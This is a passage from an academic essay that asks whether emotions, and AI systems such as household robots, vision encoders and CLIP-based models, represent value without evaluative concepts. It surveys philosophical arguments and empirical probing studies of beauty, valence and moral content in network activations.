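The household robot's state could track how close a glass is to the edge of a table without using concepts, and still not represent the edge as a bad place for a glass. To do so, the robot may seem to need an evaluative concept, a concept for how good or bad something is, such as dangerous, cruel or beautiful. Philosophers who think such concepts aren't needed have mostly argued from the emotions. For example, a toddler who fears a growling dog seems to take it to be dangerous, though she may be too young to have the concept of danger.

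### Tappolet's case from the emotions

In *Emotions Inside Out*, Tappolet argues that almost all the arguments for nonconceptual perception work just as well for emotions. She focuses mainly on episodes of basic emotions such as fear, anger and disgust. In her view, someone who fears a storm represents it as fearsome to a certain degree, and can do so without having the concept of fearsomeness.

One of Tappolet's arguments that fear represents danger nonconceptually is that people can feel many more degrees of fear than they have concepts for. Words such as "scared" and "horrified" mark only a few points on a continuous scale. This supports her conclusion only if the intensity of fear corresponds to a degree of danger, which she assumes. But people may fear the same dog more at night than in the morning, and many fear flying more than driving. A feeling that varies finely may therefore carry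 only coarse information about danger. Tappolet could call the excess fear a mistake, like a visual illusion, but it is a mistake only if the intensity of fear represents danger.

Mitchell (2020), in *On the Non-Conceptual Content of Affective-Evaluative Experience*, also believes that people represent value nonconceptually, but thinks that fineness of grain can't show this. A novice who has no aesthetic concepts beyond "beautiful" and "pretty" may still feel that van Gogh's *Starry Night* and the *Mona Lisa* are beautiful in different ways. McDowell's reply about the paint chips also applies here, because the novice can think "that kind of beauty" and may recognise it again later.

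Tappolet also points out that fear comes in degrees but has no units. It presents a furious bull as more fearsome than a mild cow and less fearsome than a dozen furious bulls. This suggests that fear has a different format from a sentence. But these features don't show that fear is about danger, since blushing has them too.

Tappolet argues that emotions break the Generality Constraint by adapting Beck's argument about animals' rough sense of quantity. Pigeons can reliably tell two numbers of pecks apart only if the smaller is at most about nine tenths of the larger. Tappolet supposes that disgust has the same limit and imagines four cheeses that are disgusting to degrees 38, 40, 47 and 50. Someone might feel less disgust at the 40 than at the 50, and less at the 38 than at the 47, but feel no difference between the 38 and the 40. A concept of disgustingness would allow that last comparison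 too. Tappolet says that she has no empirical confirmation of this, and that disgustingness doesn't correspond to any measurable quantity. Researchers could try a similar experiment on a robot model, since they can at least measure its internal state exactly and compare it with something like the probability that a glass will break.

Her best argument extends Roskies's point about learning the concept of red. Children presumably acquire the concepts fearsome and disgusting partly by feeling fear and disgust, so the feelings can't depend on the concepts. This makes it likely that disgust doesn't require the concept disgusting, but it doesn't make it likely that disgust represents anything as disgusting before the child has the concept. Children can learn which parts of their bodies are ticklish by being tickled, even though the tickle doesn't represent those parts as ticklish.

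Finally, emotions can conflict with judgements. People can fear a tiny spider they know is harmless, just as the Müller-Lyer illusion persists in people who know about it. Critics reply that the fear is irrational and the illusion isn't. Tappolet attributes the difference to people being able to train themselves out of a fear of spiders but not out of the illusion. This seems right, and it shows that fear isn't simply a judgement that something is dangerous. But the arguments as a whole support only the conclusion that if emotions represent value, they can do so without evaluative concepts.

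### Whether emotions represent value at all

In *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones think that defenders of nonconceptual representations of value must establish three things. Some internal structure must carry the content. The content must be accurate or inaccurate regardless of how an observer chooses to read it. And it must be about value, not another property that usually accompanies value. At each step, attributing content to the emotion must explain something that a simpler account would not.

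Schroeter and colleagues' simplest example is a bacterium containing tiny magnetic structures that line up with the earth's magnetic field and so point it down towards the low-oxygen water it needs to survive. The structures carry information about where the good water is, the bacterium uses them, and evolution preserved them for that reason. They therefore meet the working standard for content drawn from the theories of Coelho Mollo, Millière and Williams. Yet a purely mechanical account of the magnetism and the swimming explains everything the bacterium does. If Schroeter and colleagues are right, the working standard is too lenient, because some states that meet it represent nothing.

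Schroeter and colleagues borrow a contrast between smell and sight from the philosopher Tyler Burge to show what more a representation might need. An animal can find food by moving to wherever the smell is stronger, without representing anything beyond the smell reaching its nose. By contrast, vision works out an object's stable shape and size from a pattern of light that changes whenever the animal moves. Schroeter and colleagues doubt that emotions do anything similar for value. To do so, fear would have to separate how dangerous a dog is from how strongly a person reacts to it at that moment.

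Defenders often point out that fear can be fitting or unfitting, and take this to mean that it is accurate or inaccurate. Schroeter and colleagues answer that salivating is fitting when there is food in one's mouth, but it doesn't represent the food.

Even if fear represents something, it is hard to say why that should be danger. A frog will keep snapping indefinitely at any small, dark, moving thing, including inedible pellets, which suggests that it sees the thing as small, dark and moving rather than as nourishing. Fear might likewise represent bared teeth and sudden movement rather than danger. The feeling can't settle which, because how fear feels now doesn't determine what else one would fear, let alone what one would be right to fear. Looking at what usually causes fear doesn't help either, since many things cause fear without deserving it.

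Jesse Prinz and Caroline Price appeal to biological function. They argue that fear is about threats because animals that felt fear avoided threats and survived. Schroeter and colleagues object that this confuses how an ability originated with why an individual does what it does now. For example, children choose ice cream over broccoli because it is sweet. Evolution may have favoured a taste for sweetness because sweet foods were nutritious, but it would be odd to say that a child perceives the ice cream as nutritious.

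The same disagreement arises over the glass. Because the robot learned from people who kept glasses from falling, a theory based on training history might say that the state represents a risk of breakage. Schroeter and colleagues would presumably say that it represents a distance, unless the robot's behaviour required more. Researchers could test this by putting the glass in the middle of the table under a wobbling shelf, or by replacing it with an unbreakable plastic cup at the edge. If the state rose in the first case and fell in the second, distance could not explain the changes. Schroeter and colleagues claim only that nobody has yet met the burden of showing that emotions represent value, not that emotions don't represent it. This burden may be easier to meet for a network, because researchers can vary the situation and measure the state directly.

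### Value as a way of responding

Deonna and Teroni (2022), in *Emotions and Their Correctness Conditions*, accept that emotions evaluate things but deny that they represent value. They compare emotions to beliefs. A belief that there is beer in the fridge is correct only if it is true, but the belief is about beer, not truth. The attitude of believing ties it to truth, because believing a claim involves relying on it in reasoning and responding to evidence for and against it. Similarly, a person who fears a dog represents the dog and some of its features, such as its teeth. The evaluation consists in how the person engages with the dog, and the fear is correct only if the dog is a threat. In other work, they describe emotions as felt bodily stances, which a model without a body or feelings would lack.

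On this "attitude view", value concepts could still come from emotions. In *Which attitudes for the fitting attitude analysis of value?*, Deonna and Teroni try to explain value in terms of the emotions that fit it, without presupposing that people already have value concepts. If their explanation works, it undercuts Tappolet's argument from learning, because emotions could teach people what is fearsome without representing it as fearsome.

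Rossi and Tappolet, in *What kind of evaluative states are emotions?*, reply that the comparison with belief does not show that value is absent from an emotion's content. They also raise a dilemma about what makes fear correct. If a correct fear is one that corresponds to the facts, then fear looks like a perception of value after all. If it is one that a person ought to have, it is unclear why its correctness should depend on the dog being a threat in particular.

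In *How (Not) to Think of Emotions as Evaluative Attitudes* (2017), Jean Moritz Müller argues that the attitude view doesn't explain how an emotion could make anyone aware of value. His *In Defence of the Content-Priority View of Emotion* (2021) defends the view that emotions are responses to value that a person has registered in an earlier state. On this view, someone who gets angry because a remark was offensive must first have registered that it was offensive. This leaves open whether the earlier state required the concept *offensive*.

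Grzankowski (2025), in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, thinks that the main arguments on both sides are inconclusive but that experiments could help. He contrasts a gear in a watch with a desert ant. The gear moves with the minute hand, and a watchmaker designed it to do so, but it doesn't represent the hand's position. A foraging ant keeps track of its distance and direction from its nest. If an experimenter moves the ant, it walks to where the nest would have been had it not been moved, fails to find it, and searches in widening loops until it does. Something in the ant must stand in for the nest while the nest is absent, and must be available to the processes that start and stop the search.

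If emotions represent value, fear of a dog should involve an internal stand-in for danger, which different processes can use even when nothing dangerous is in view. On the attitude view, fear should involve only a distinctive way of processing the dog. An interpretability researcher could look for such a stand-in in a robot's model by finding a direction that distinguishes dangerous from safe objects and adding it to the model's activations for a harmless object. It would be evidence of a stand-in if the robot then moved more slowly around the object, planned later routes to avoid it, and also called it unsafe when asked. If the change only made the robot's arm hesitate, the direction might just help produce hesitation.

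### Three grades of value-relevance

It helps to distinguish three grades of value-relevance, because evidence for a lower grade is easily mistaken for evidence for a higher one.

The lowest level is correlation. A state in an image classifier that responds to brown patches on fruit will correlate with whether the fruit is rotten, even if the classifier's only task is to tell apples from pears. A state that predicts people's beauty ratings might also only correlate with value. Correlation with value requires no concepts on any of these views, and the state doesn't even have to represent anything.

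The middle grade is steering, where a state moves a system towards or away from something, as in the magnetic bacterium. No one in the debate thinks that steering requires concepts. Deonna and Teroni would say that fear does much more than steer, since it responds to evidence about threats, but they locate its evaluative side in how a person responds rather than in anything represented. Researchers can establish steering fairly directly by changing an activation and observing what a robot does.

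In the highest grade, a state represents something as good or bad. AlphaZero is a plausible example. For each chess position it considers, its network estimates, as a single number, how well the game will turn out for the player to move. The program computes this number for positions that are not on the board and uses it to decide which continuations to explore, and the number can be wrong, so it is much more like the ant's stand-in for home than like the watch gear. The number also varies by degree and has no obvious way to express a negation or an "or", so it is probably not a concept. Within chess, a good position is more or less one from which a player can expect to do well, so the number arguably represents positions as good or bad, although a sceptic could say that it represents only the likely result, which is a plain fact about the game, and that "good" is our word for it. It is much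 less clear what a system would have to estimate to represent cruelty as bad.

The views disagree most about this highest grade:

- For Tappolet, representing something as bad doesn't require evaluative concepts, at least where basic emotions are concerned.
- Mitchell agrees for some unfamiliar experiences, but his argument concerns conscious experience and so doesn't transfer directly to a network.
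- McDowell and Brewer hold that perceptual experience has conceptual content, so seeing something as bad would require the concept of badness or a concept like it.
- On the attitude view, emotions don't reach this grade. A judgement that the dog is dangerous does, and it requires concepts, but the view needn't rule out other states that register value without them.
- Schroeter and colleagues leave open whether anything reaches this grade without concepts, and ask for evidence.

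A representation of the highest grade may not always steer behaviour. Tappolet has argued that people can feel fear without wanting to escape, as when Charles is terrified by a green slime in a horror film but stays in his seat. In *Are emotions perceptions of value (and why this matters)?*, Kurth, Crosby and Basse (2018) doubt this because Charles may only be aroused and startled, or he may want to escape but want to see the film more. If Tappolet is right, a model could represent something as dangerous without this affecting what it does, and researchers who tested only its behaviour would miss the representation.

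### Can such a state justify a verdict?

McDowell and Brewer hold that only something conceptual can be a reason for a belief, which would limit the importance of nonconceptual states even if they exist. They argue that a reason must be able to support a belief as a premise supports a conclusion, and that only concepts take part in inference. So any experience that gives people reasons must have conceptual content. Alex Byrne notes in *Perception and conceptual content* (2013) that this argument moves from the near-platitude that experiences justify beliefs to a controversial conclusion. Applied to emotions, the argument implies that nonconceptual fear can cause people to judge that a storm is dangerous but can't justify that judgment.

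According to Thaning in *McDowell's New Conceptualism*, McDowell later gave up the idea that the experience must already contain everything in the judgement, but still held that experiences can justify judgements only if their content is conceptual.

Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, holds that a nonconceptual experience can make a judgement rational if the two are suitably related. The same shape can be seen as a square or as a diamond, and each way of seeing it can be right or wrong about the object. If an experience of something as diamond-shaped is right, the judgement "that's a diamond" is true. The experience therefore seems to support the judgement, even if the viewer had no concept of a diamond when she first saw the shape.

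Peacocke's reply works well for shapes, but it may not extend to value. Schroeter and colleagues observe that seeing an exact shade of red supports the belief that an apple is red because anything of that shade is red. But if anger on its own represents only something like a sneer or a raised voice, perceiving one accurately wouldn't guarantee that the judgement "that was offensive" is true, since many raised voices aren't offensive. The reply therefore helps with value only if the emotion itself represents value.

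Tappolet considers the theory that a judgement is justified if it comes from a reliable process, but she doubts that emotions are reliable enough, since people fear harmless spiders and often fail to fear climate change. She prefers Arnon Cahen's idea that nonconceptual content consists partly in finding certain activities "primitively compelling", meaning that one has a reason to do them that doesn't derive from any other reason. On this view, seeing a mug as graspable involves finding it appropriate to grasp it, and fearing a storm involves finding it compelling to get out of the way. Someone who has learned the concept "fearsome" also finds it compelling to judge that the storm is fearsome. Tappolet concedes that the account needs more work because it isn't obvious why finding something compelling should amount to having a reason, and this gap is serious because prejudiced people also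 find their judgements compelling.

Mitchell largely accepts McDowell and Brewer's restriction. He describes a viewer who has never seen art about the sublime and is moved by Caspar David Friedrich's *Wanderer above the Sea of Fog* in a way that is new to her. She can say that it isn't like anything else she has seen, but she can't identify the quality that moves her or recognise it in another painting. Years later, after learning the concept, she may remember the experience and realise that it was one of sublimity. Mitchell takes this as evidence that she had represented sublimity all along, though he allows that she may have registered only some unspecified value. In either case, the experience gave her no reason to judge the painting sublime, because she couldn't have understood that judgement.

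Suppose a VLM condemns the treatment of a dog in a photograph, and researchers trace the verdict to a nonconceptual state. McDowell and Brewer would say that the state caused the verdict but was not the model's reason for it. Any reasons the model gave would have to come from somewhere else, and might have had nothing to do with how it reached the verdict. Peacocke could say that the state supports the verdict if the state's accuracy would make the verdict true. Tappolet's account is harder to apply. The nearest thing the model has to finding a verdict compelling is a disposition to give it, and training produces such dispositions whether or not the verdicts are good.

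People who use the model don't have to settle this dispute. A smoke alarm gives people a good reason to leave a building, even though the alarm itself has no reasons, as long as they have evidence that it is reliable. For many moral verdicts, this evidence is hard to get because there is no agreed set of right answers. Kurth and colleagues give the example of two diners who disagree about whether a roast guinea pig is disgusting. The diners might still disagree even if they agreed on every fact and agreed that neither was judging under distorting conditions.

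A state can also be a better guide than a verdict without justifying that verdict. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. Tappolet holds that Huck's feelings follow his reasons better than his considered judgement does, because the judgement leaves out the fact that Jim is a friend who needs help. Similarly, a model could have a state that responds to cruelty when the model's written verdict follows a bad rule.

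### Betrayal and what things let one do

Danger and beauty are often visible, but betrayal usually isn't. Whether a woman who hands an envelope to a stranger is betraying her friend depends on what she promised, what she knows and why she is doing it. A photograph of the handover could look exactly the same if she were doing her friend a favour.

Some people seem to see moral properties directly. The philosopher Gilbert Harman described someone who turns a corner and sees a group of young people set fire to a cat. The onlooker doesn't need to work out that this is wrong. But Harman thought such an observation depends on moral views the observer already has, so the fact that a moral response is immediate doesn't show that it is nonconceptual.

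In Mitchell's more promising example, a child feels uneasy about somebody's smile and only later learns that it was insincere. The child responds to something morally relevant before she has the concept for it. But an insincere smile can look different from a sincere one, while the envelope has no such visible sign. The child may have registered only that something about the smile was unpleasant.

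People can become afraid of a storm because they heard about it on the radio. Their belief that a storm is coming is conceptual, but Tappolet thinks the fear it causes has the same kind of nonconceptual content as fear at the sight of a storm. Her account suggests that someone could similarly use concepts to work out who promised what to whom, and then register how bad the situation was in a graded, nonconceptual way. Tappolet thinks it plausible that her account covers emotions such as indignation, but she leaves the question open. Kurth and colleagues argue that accounts of this kind need to explain why fear of a dog should depend on another mental state for access to the dog but have direct access to its fearsomeness.

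Danger also resembles an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for something that an object or place lets a particular creature do or exposes it to. A mug affords grasping to a creature with hands, and a cliff edge affords falling. Perceiving an affordance doesn't obviously require concepts, and robots are a natural place to look for this kind of perception, since developers train them to choose movements that work. But a fall is bad only for something that it would harm or whose goals it would frustrate. A robot could represent that a glass can fall without representing that this would be bad. Betrayal resembles an affordance even less, because it is a relation between other people and may give an onlooker nothing to do.

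Betrayal also has a structure that danger lacks. If Ann betrayed Bob, it doesn't follow that Bob betrayed Ann, and a state that represented only that something bad had happened between them would not distinguish the two cases. To test whether a VLM distinguishes them, researchers could give it the same photograph with background stories that differ only in who had promised what to whom. If a state responded to the broken promise and distinguished the betrayer from the victim, even in combinations unlikely to have appeared in training, the model would be combining representations of people and roles in much the way the Generality Constraint requires. Strong evidence that a model detects betrayal would therefore also be evidence that it has something like concepts of who did what, even if its representation of how bad the betrayal was were nonconceptual.

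## Do models trained only on images carry information about value?

Language is an obvious source of evaluative concepts, so it is natural to look for value without those concepts in a network that has never processed language. In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) tested how well the activations of 180 vision models predict what people feel when they look at pictures. None of the models had been trained to predict feelings.

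Most of the models fall into three groups, according to how much they learned from words. Object-recognition networks learn to sort photographs into categories such as "golden retriever", usually from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. People supplied the labels, but they didn't label anything as good or bad. Self-supervised networks learn without labels. A typical one receives two altered copies of the same photograph, cropped or recoloured differently, and learns to give them similar activations while giving other photographs different ones. CLIP and its relatives learn from images with captions, so Conwell and colleagues don't count them as purely perceptual.

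### Predicting feelings from activations

The human ratings cover two sets of pictures. The first, OASIS, contains 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. One group of 822 people rated them for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and arousal (how stirring they are), and another 751 people rated their beauty. The second set, from the psychologist Edward Vessel, contains artworks, faces, buildings and landscapes, and has only beauty ratings.

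For every layer of every model, the researchers recorded the activations for each picture and compressed them if there were too many to handle. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the picture's average rating, which is a graded score rather than a yes-or-no label. The probe was a ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large weights. They fitted it on all the pictures but one, predicted the rating of the one left out, and repeated this for each picture. The networks' own weights stayed fixed throughout.

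No model could predict the ratings perfectly, because the ratings are partly noise. A different group of people would have given slightly different averages. Conwell and colleagues therefore report the share of *explainable* variance, which is

r² / r_split²

where r is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and r_split measures how well the averages from one random half of the raters match those from the other half. These are the average results for the 72 object-recognition networks, using each network's best layer:

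| Rating | Correlation (r) | Rater reliability (r_split) | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal (OASIS) | 0.69 | 0.96 | 51% |
| Valence (OASIS) | 0.66 | 0.99 | 45% |
| Beauty (OASIS) | 0.75 | 0.99 | 57% |
| Beauty (Vessel) | 0.67 | 0.86 | 61% |

The last row has a lower correlation than the one above it but a higher score, because Vessel's raters agreed less, so there was less to explain. The average across all four rows is 53.5%. The best network trained without captions reached 72.9%.

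Training accounts for most of this predictive accuracy. When the researchers repeated the regression on copies of the networks with random weights, no copy predicted any rating better than its trained counterpart. Predictions also improved almost steadily from the first layers to the last. The 22 self-supervised networks did as well as the networks trained on category labels, with mean correlations of 0.688 and 0.685. So a network's activations can predict how people feel about a photograph even if the network was trained without labels for what photographs show.

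The average object-recognition network also came closer to the group's beauty ratings than 74% of the individual OASIS raters, but for valence it came closer than only 17% of them. This comparison favors the networks, because the researchers fitted the regression to the group average while each rater gave only their own opinion. When they fitted it to one person's beauty ratings at a time, the mean correlation dropped to 0.43, or about 18% of the variance. Individual correlations ranged from slightly below zero to 0.67 and were lower for people with unusual taste, so the information in the activations is mostly about common taste.

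### Adding language, then taking the picture away

In *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) used the same method to ask how much of this information words can capture. They used only the OASIS beauty ratings and left out object-recognition networks because category labels are already a little linguistic. The 18 self-supervised networks they tested explained 60.7% of the explainable variance on average. The best, trained on roughly a billion pictures, explained 74.6%.

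OpenAI's CLIP models did better, with 80.5% to 87%. But CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, far more than most of the image-only networks had, and some of those captions presumably contain phrases like "a beautiful sunset". The advantage could come from the amount of data, from the evaluative words, or from language in general.

The SLIP family of models allows a fairer comparison. Its developers trained networks of three sizes on the same 15 million pictures in three ways: on the pictures alone, on matching pictures with captions, and on both tasks together. Networks trained to match captions did not differ significantly from those trained on pictures alone in how well they predicted beauty (the gap was about one percentage point). Networks trained on both tasks did 6.7 points better than those trained on pictures alone, so language seems to help a little when added to visual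 learning. In the larger survey, OpenAI's biggest CLIP model was still 12 points ahead of the SLIP network with the same architecture, which Conwell and colleagues take as a strong sign that the choice of training pictures matters too.

In the last step, the researchers tested the effect of removing the picture. They used a captioning system in which a projector turns the output of CLIP's image encoder into ten vectors for the language model GPT-2, which then writes a caption. They fitted their regression at each stage. CLIP's image encoder explained 84.8% of the explainable variance, and GPT-2's activations while it processed the ten vectors explained about the same amount, at most 85.3%. When they gave GPT-2 only the finished caption, the figure fell to 38.6%. Counts of the words in the captions explained 19.4%.

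Information about beauty therefore entered the language model more or less intact, in a form that corresponded to no particular words, but the sentence the model produced was missing over half of it. Conwell and colleagues suggest that this gap could measure ineffability, the extent to which an experience of beauty cannot be put into words.

But the gap depends heavily on the tools. The researchers tried three captioning systems and three language models to read the captions. The best pairing scored 59.9%, while CLIP's encoder scored 82.7% in the same comparison. With the same captions, a better language model raised the score from 38.6% to 51.6%. Better captions added another eight points.

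These captioning systems date from 2021 and 2022, and nobody seems to have repeated the beauty experiment with current ones. Some evidence hints that richer descriptions would narrow the gap. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) found that caption embeddings sometimes outperformed image features at predicting how similar people judge two pictures to be, and that machine-written captions sometimes outperformed human ones. But judging similarity is a different task from judging beauty, and may require only a caption that describes what is in the picture.

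There is also a more basic problem with treating the gap as ineffability. The captioning systems had the job of saying what was in each picture, and nobody asked them how beautiful it was. A person who describes a photograph as "a man standing on a beach" may be perfectly able to add that it is a dull photograph. Researchers can ask a vision-language model for a rating directly, and in *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) the best model's stated ratings correlated with human averages at 84% to 89% of the level at which the human raters agreed with one another. For valence the figure was over 98%, and for arousal only 56% to 68%. Squared, to make them roughly comparable with Conwell's scores, these come to over 96% for valence and between 31% and 46% for arousal. The pictures and models were different, so the numbers can't be set side by side too strictly, but they make it hard to believe that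 pleasantness is beyond words for a current VLM. (A stated rating may still draw on other information than a probe does. According to *Lost in Read-out* (2026), models asked about technical image quality partly answer according to how appealing the picture looks.)

The finding that GPT-2 added nothing also doesn't seem to hold for newer models. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) reports that probes could accurately read more aesthetic attributes from the language part of a VLM than from its vision encoder, although the encoder was better for some, such as vivid colour in one small model.

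### What the probe could be picking up

A probe for beauty might succeed because the network recognises kinds of things. If people like sunsets and dislike snakes, a network that can tell them apart already has most of what a regression needs, and the regression only has to learn which one people like. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. When Conwell's team compared 24 networks with the same architecture, each trained on a different visual task, the ones trained to recognise objects and scenes predicted feelings best. The preprint abstract of *The perceptual primacy of feeling* credited "rich, pre-conceptual abstraction" for the results. The success of the self-supervised networks may not support this, because, as the published paper concedes, such networks may learn categories implicitly, and the features that predict feelings often predict categories too.

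Recognising broad kinds of image can't fully explain the predictions, because they also worked within a single kind. For the faces in Vessel's set, the mean correlation with beauty ratings was 0.88, and knowing that a picture shows a face doesn't help predict which face people will prefer. For landscapes in OASIS, the correlation was 0.76, averaged over the three ratings. Art was much harder to predict, at 0.45, but people also disagree much more about art.

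A regression fitted to the networks' activations for one kind of picture predicted the beauty of another kind only where the pictures were alike. A regression fitted to landscapes in one set predicted the beauty of landscapes in the other with a correlation of 0.45 to 0.47, but one fitted to faces predicted the beauty of OASIS pictures with an average correlation of only 0.055. This suggests that the networks have no single state for beauty. Their activations apparently contain information about what makes a face attractive and what makes a landscape attractive, but the two have little in common, whereas anyone with the concept of beauty can apply it to both. The layout of valence and arousal in CLIP's features also seems to vary with the pictures. In *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision-Language Representations of Built Environments* (2026), valence was organised more coherently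 than arousal for photographs of built environments, while the two were more evenly matched for OASIS.

*Projecting Beauty* (Kovalenko, Rusnak and colleagues, 2026) reports the same limit with newer encoders. The researchers trained small networks to predict photography enthusiasts' scores for photographs from the features of five frozen vision models. DINOv3, which is trained on images alone, gave the best predictions (r = 0.757), ahead of SigLIP2, a relative of CLIP (0.693). The researchers took features from small patches for one model and from whole segmented regions for the other, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. They then applied the trained networks to computer renderings of churches and city blocks. The five networks gave high scores to different parts of the buildings, even though they had been trained on the same scores. The researchers' explanation is that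 the networks had learned what a well-exposed, well-composed photograph looks like, which doesn't apply to a rendering of a laser-scanned vault.

The same study also tried to measure beauty without human ratings. Some of these models place pictures and phrases in a common space, so one can measure how close each part of a building lies to the phrase "beautiful object". At first, the models' profiles of the different parts of buildings barely agreed, with a mean correlation of 0.035. One reason is that words have their own associations, so "decoration" may sit closer to "beautiful object" than "floor" does, whatever the decoration looks like. After the researchers removed the direction for each part's name, the mean correlation rose to 0.352. Several independently trained models therefore have something in common that did not come from a regression on ratings. But the phrase-based maps had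 almost no relation to those from the other methods, including the networks trained on photograph scores, with point-by-point correlations between −0.04 and +0.05. Nobody has asked people to rate these buildings part by part, so it isn't known whether either kind of map matches human taste.

### Emotion categories and single units

In *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024) searched VGG-16, an older object-recognition network, for individual filters that respond most to pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures. They counted a filter as selective only if it had the same preference in two separate picture sets. They found more such filters than chance would produce and, from the fifth layer on, more than in an untrained copy of the network.

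The researchers then replaced the network's final layer, which names objects, with one they trained to recognise emotional categories. When they silenced the filters selective for unpleasant pictures, the new layer's score for recognising those pictures (F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms) fell from 0.62 to as little as 0.13 in one picture set. Silencing the same number of random filters made almost no difference. Amplifying the selective filters raised the score to as much as 0.69.

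This causal result shows that the added layer relied on those filters, which is unsurprising because Liu and colleagues had trained that layer on human ratings. They didn't show that the original network used the filters to register unpleasantness, or for anything besides recognising objects. They used greyscale pictures to rule out colour as the explanation, and found that a standard summary of the pictures' low-level layout couldn't separate the emotional categories. They could not rule out that the filters respond to faces or living things, which are probably more common in some categories than in others.

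EmoNet, an earlier network, is one step further from pure vision because it predicts which emotion a picture would evoke. Kragel, Reddan and colleagues adapted it from the object-recognition network AlexNet in *Emotion schemas are embedded in the human visual system* (2019). They tested it on 25,000 pictures and 20 emotion categories, and it could reliably identify 11 of the categories, according to CU Boulder's *A computer system that knows how you feel* (2019). It was more than 95% accurate for pictures that evoke craving or sexual desire, but did poorly on confusion, awe and surprise. According to *Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images*, EmoNet's output also predicted ratings of valence and arousal for other pictures, and Kragel's team thought valence and arousal might emerge from the more detailed emotion categories.

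EmoNet mistakenly predicted anxiety for a black screen and craving for a red one. It predicted amusement for a picture of one puppy, but romance for a picture of two. It had evidently learned to associate pairs with romance, a useful statistical rule for photographs of people. Because its developers trained it on emotion categories, it provides little evidence about what a network learns from images without emotion labels.

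Sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, would be a better tool for that question. If one feature responded to snarling dogs, car crashes and collapsing roofs, that grouping could not have come from human raters. So far, researchers have mainly used sparse autoencoders to look for other things. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) describes features in DINOv2, an image-only encoder, that respond to families of object categories. The examples in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) include features for blond hair, land and water backgrounds, and pictures that contain writing. Comparable work on threat, violence or emotion in vision encoders is hard to find.

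All of this evidence shows only correlation, the lowest level on the scale that runs through steering to representing something as good or bad. A network that only outputs object names does not approach or avoid anything, so its states have no behavior to steer. These states also do not meet the working standard for content, because training preserved them for helping to sort photographs. Conwell and colleagues call them "statistical proxies" for human feelings. CLIP is a harder case. Training may have preserved some of its states because they track where people write "beautiful", but their content could then concern captions rather than beauty. The correlations still matter because developers build such encoders into VLMs and robot models.

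### Moral content in CLIP

Photographs of people were the hardest OASIS category to predict, and most moral content involves people. In *MoralCLIP*, Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) tried to reorganise CLIP's embeddings around moral content. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral intuitions into five areas: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, respect and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. A photograph can count as showing the virtue, the vice or neither in each area.

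Their 15,000 training pictures included 2,401 from a database that 2,716 people had rated for moral content. The rest came from ImageNet and a large web collection, and a classifier trained on the human-rated pictures supplied their moral labels. A captioning model described all of them. The researchers then trained CLIP further with a combined loss,

L = (1 − λ) · L_CLIP + λ · L_moral

where L_CLIP is the usual penalty for failing to match pictures with their captions and λ sets the balance. The moral term penalises any difference between how similar two items are in the embedding and how similar their sets of moral labels A and B are, which the researchers define as 2|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| − 1. This is 1 if the labels are identical and −1 if there is no overlap. A handshake and a family caring for a dog should therefore end up close together if they share the same virtues, although they look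 nothing alike.

To test MoralCLIP, the researchers took a human-rated photograph, ranked the others by similarity to it, and checked whether those that shared a moral label came first. Ordinary CLIP scored 42.1% and the best version of MoralCLIP scored 71.7%, where 100% is a perfect ranking. Further training on the same kind of pictures and captions, without the moral labels, raised CLIP's score only to 43.0%. Given a black-and-white photograph of a handshake, ordinary CLIP returned other black-and-white photographs, while MoralCLIP returned scenes of companionship and shared work.

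Condez and colleagues conclude that moral understanding needs explicit guidance and doesn't emerge from ordinary image-text training. Their retrieval test doesn't quite support this, because it measures how much moral content contributes to *overall* similarity. Photographs also differ in objects, colours, setting and style, so moral content could be clearly present in an embedding and still have little effect on overall similarity. The classifier that labelled the training pictures suggests that something like this is true. The researchers built it from a CLIP image encoder by retraining only the last layer and adding five small output networks, using about 1,900 rated photographs. It reached an average F1 of 0.80 across the five areas, and so little retraining could hardly have created all the information it needed.

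Much of that information is probably about objects. Condez and colleagues noticed that ordinary CLIP already grouped some pictures by moral category, and they attributed this to weapons, which are associated with harm, and animals, which are associated with care. Their classifier doesn't show how much a probe could read from unmodified CLIP, because CLIP's last layer was changed. Fitting a linear probe to the frozen encoder would be a simple way to find out.

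The labels are unreliable. When the researchers asked students to label 200 of the pictures, the students' agreement with one another was 0.42 for care and only 0.18 for fairness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier's agreement with the students' majority label ranged from 0.45 for care to 0.02 for respect for authority, which is no better than guessing. Much of what MoralCLIP learned about authority may therefore have been noise, although the retrieval test used only the human-rated photographs.

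The classifier did well on loyalty and betrayal in the human-rated set, with an F1 of 0.81. It could do so even if a photograph of a betrayal can look exactly like a photograph of a favour, because the researchers labelled a picture as betrayal when raters found it immoral and relevant to loyalty. Raters didn't have to judge whether one person in the picture had betrayed another, and a classifier could score well without telling the betrayer from the victim.

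## Do vision-language models see more than they say?

The image encoders in vision-language models carry some information about beauty and harm, but how much of it reaches the models' answers is a separate question. Researchers have measured the information lost between encoder and answer most carefully for plain visual facts, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera.

### Encoders that outperform the models built on them

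In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared VLMs with their own encoders on six tasks that require close attention to pictures but little other knowledge. Each VLM used a projector to connect one of four encoders to the language model Vicuna. Building the VLMs did not change the encoders' weights, so each VLM contained exactly the same encoder it was compared with.

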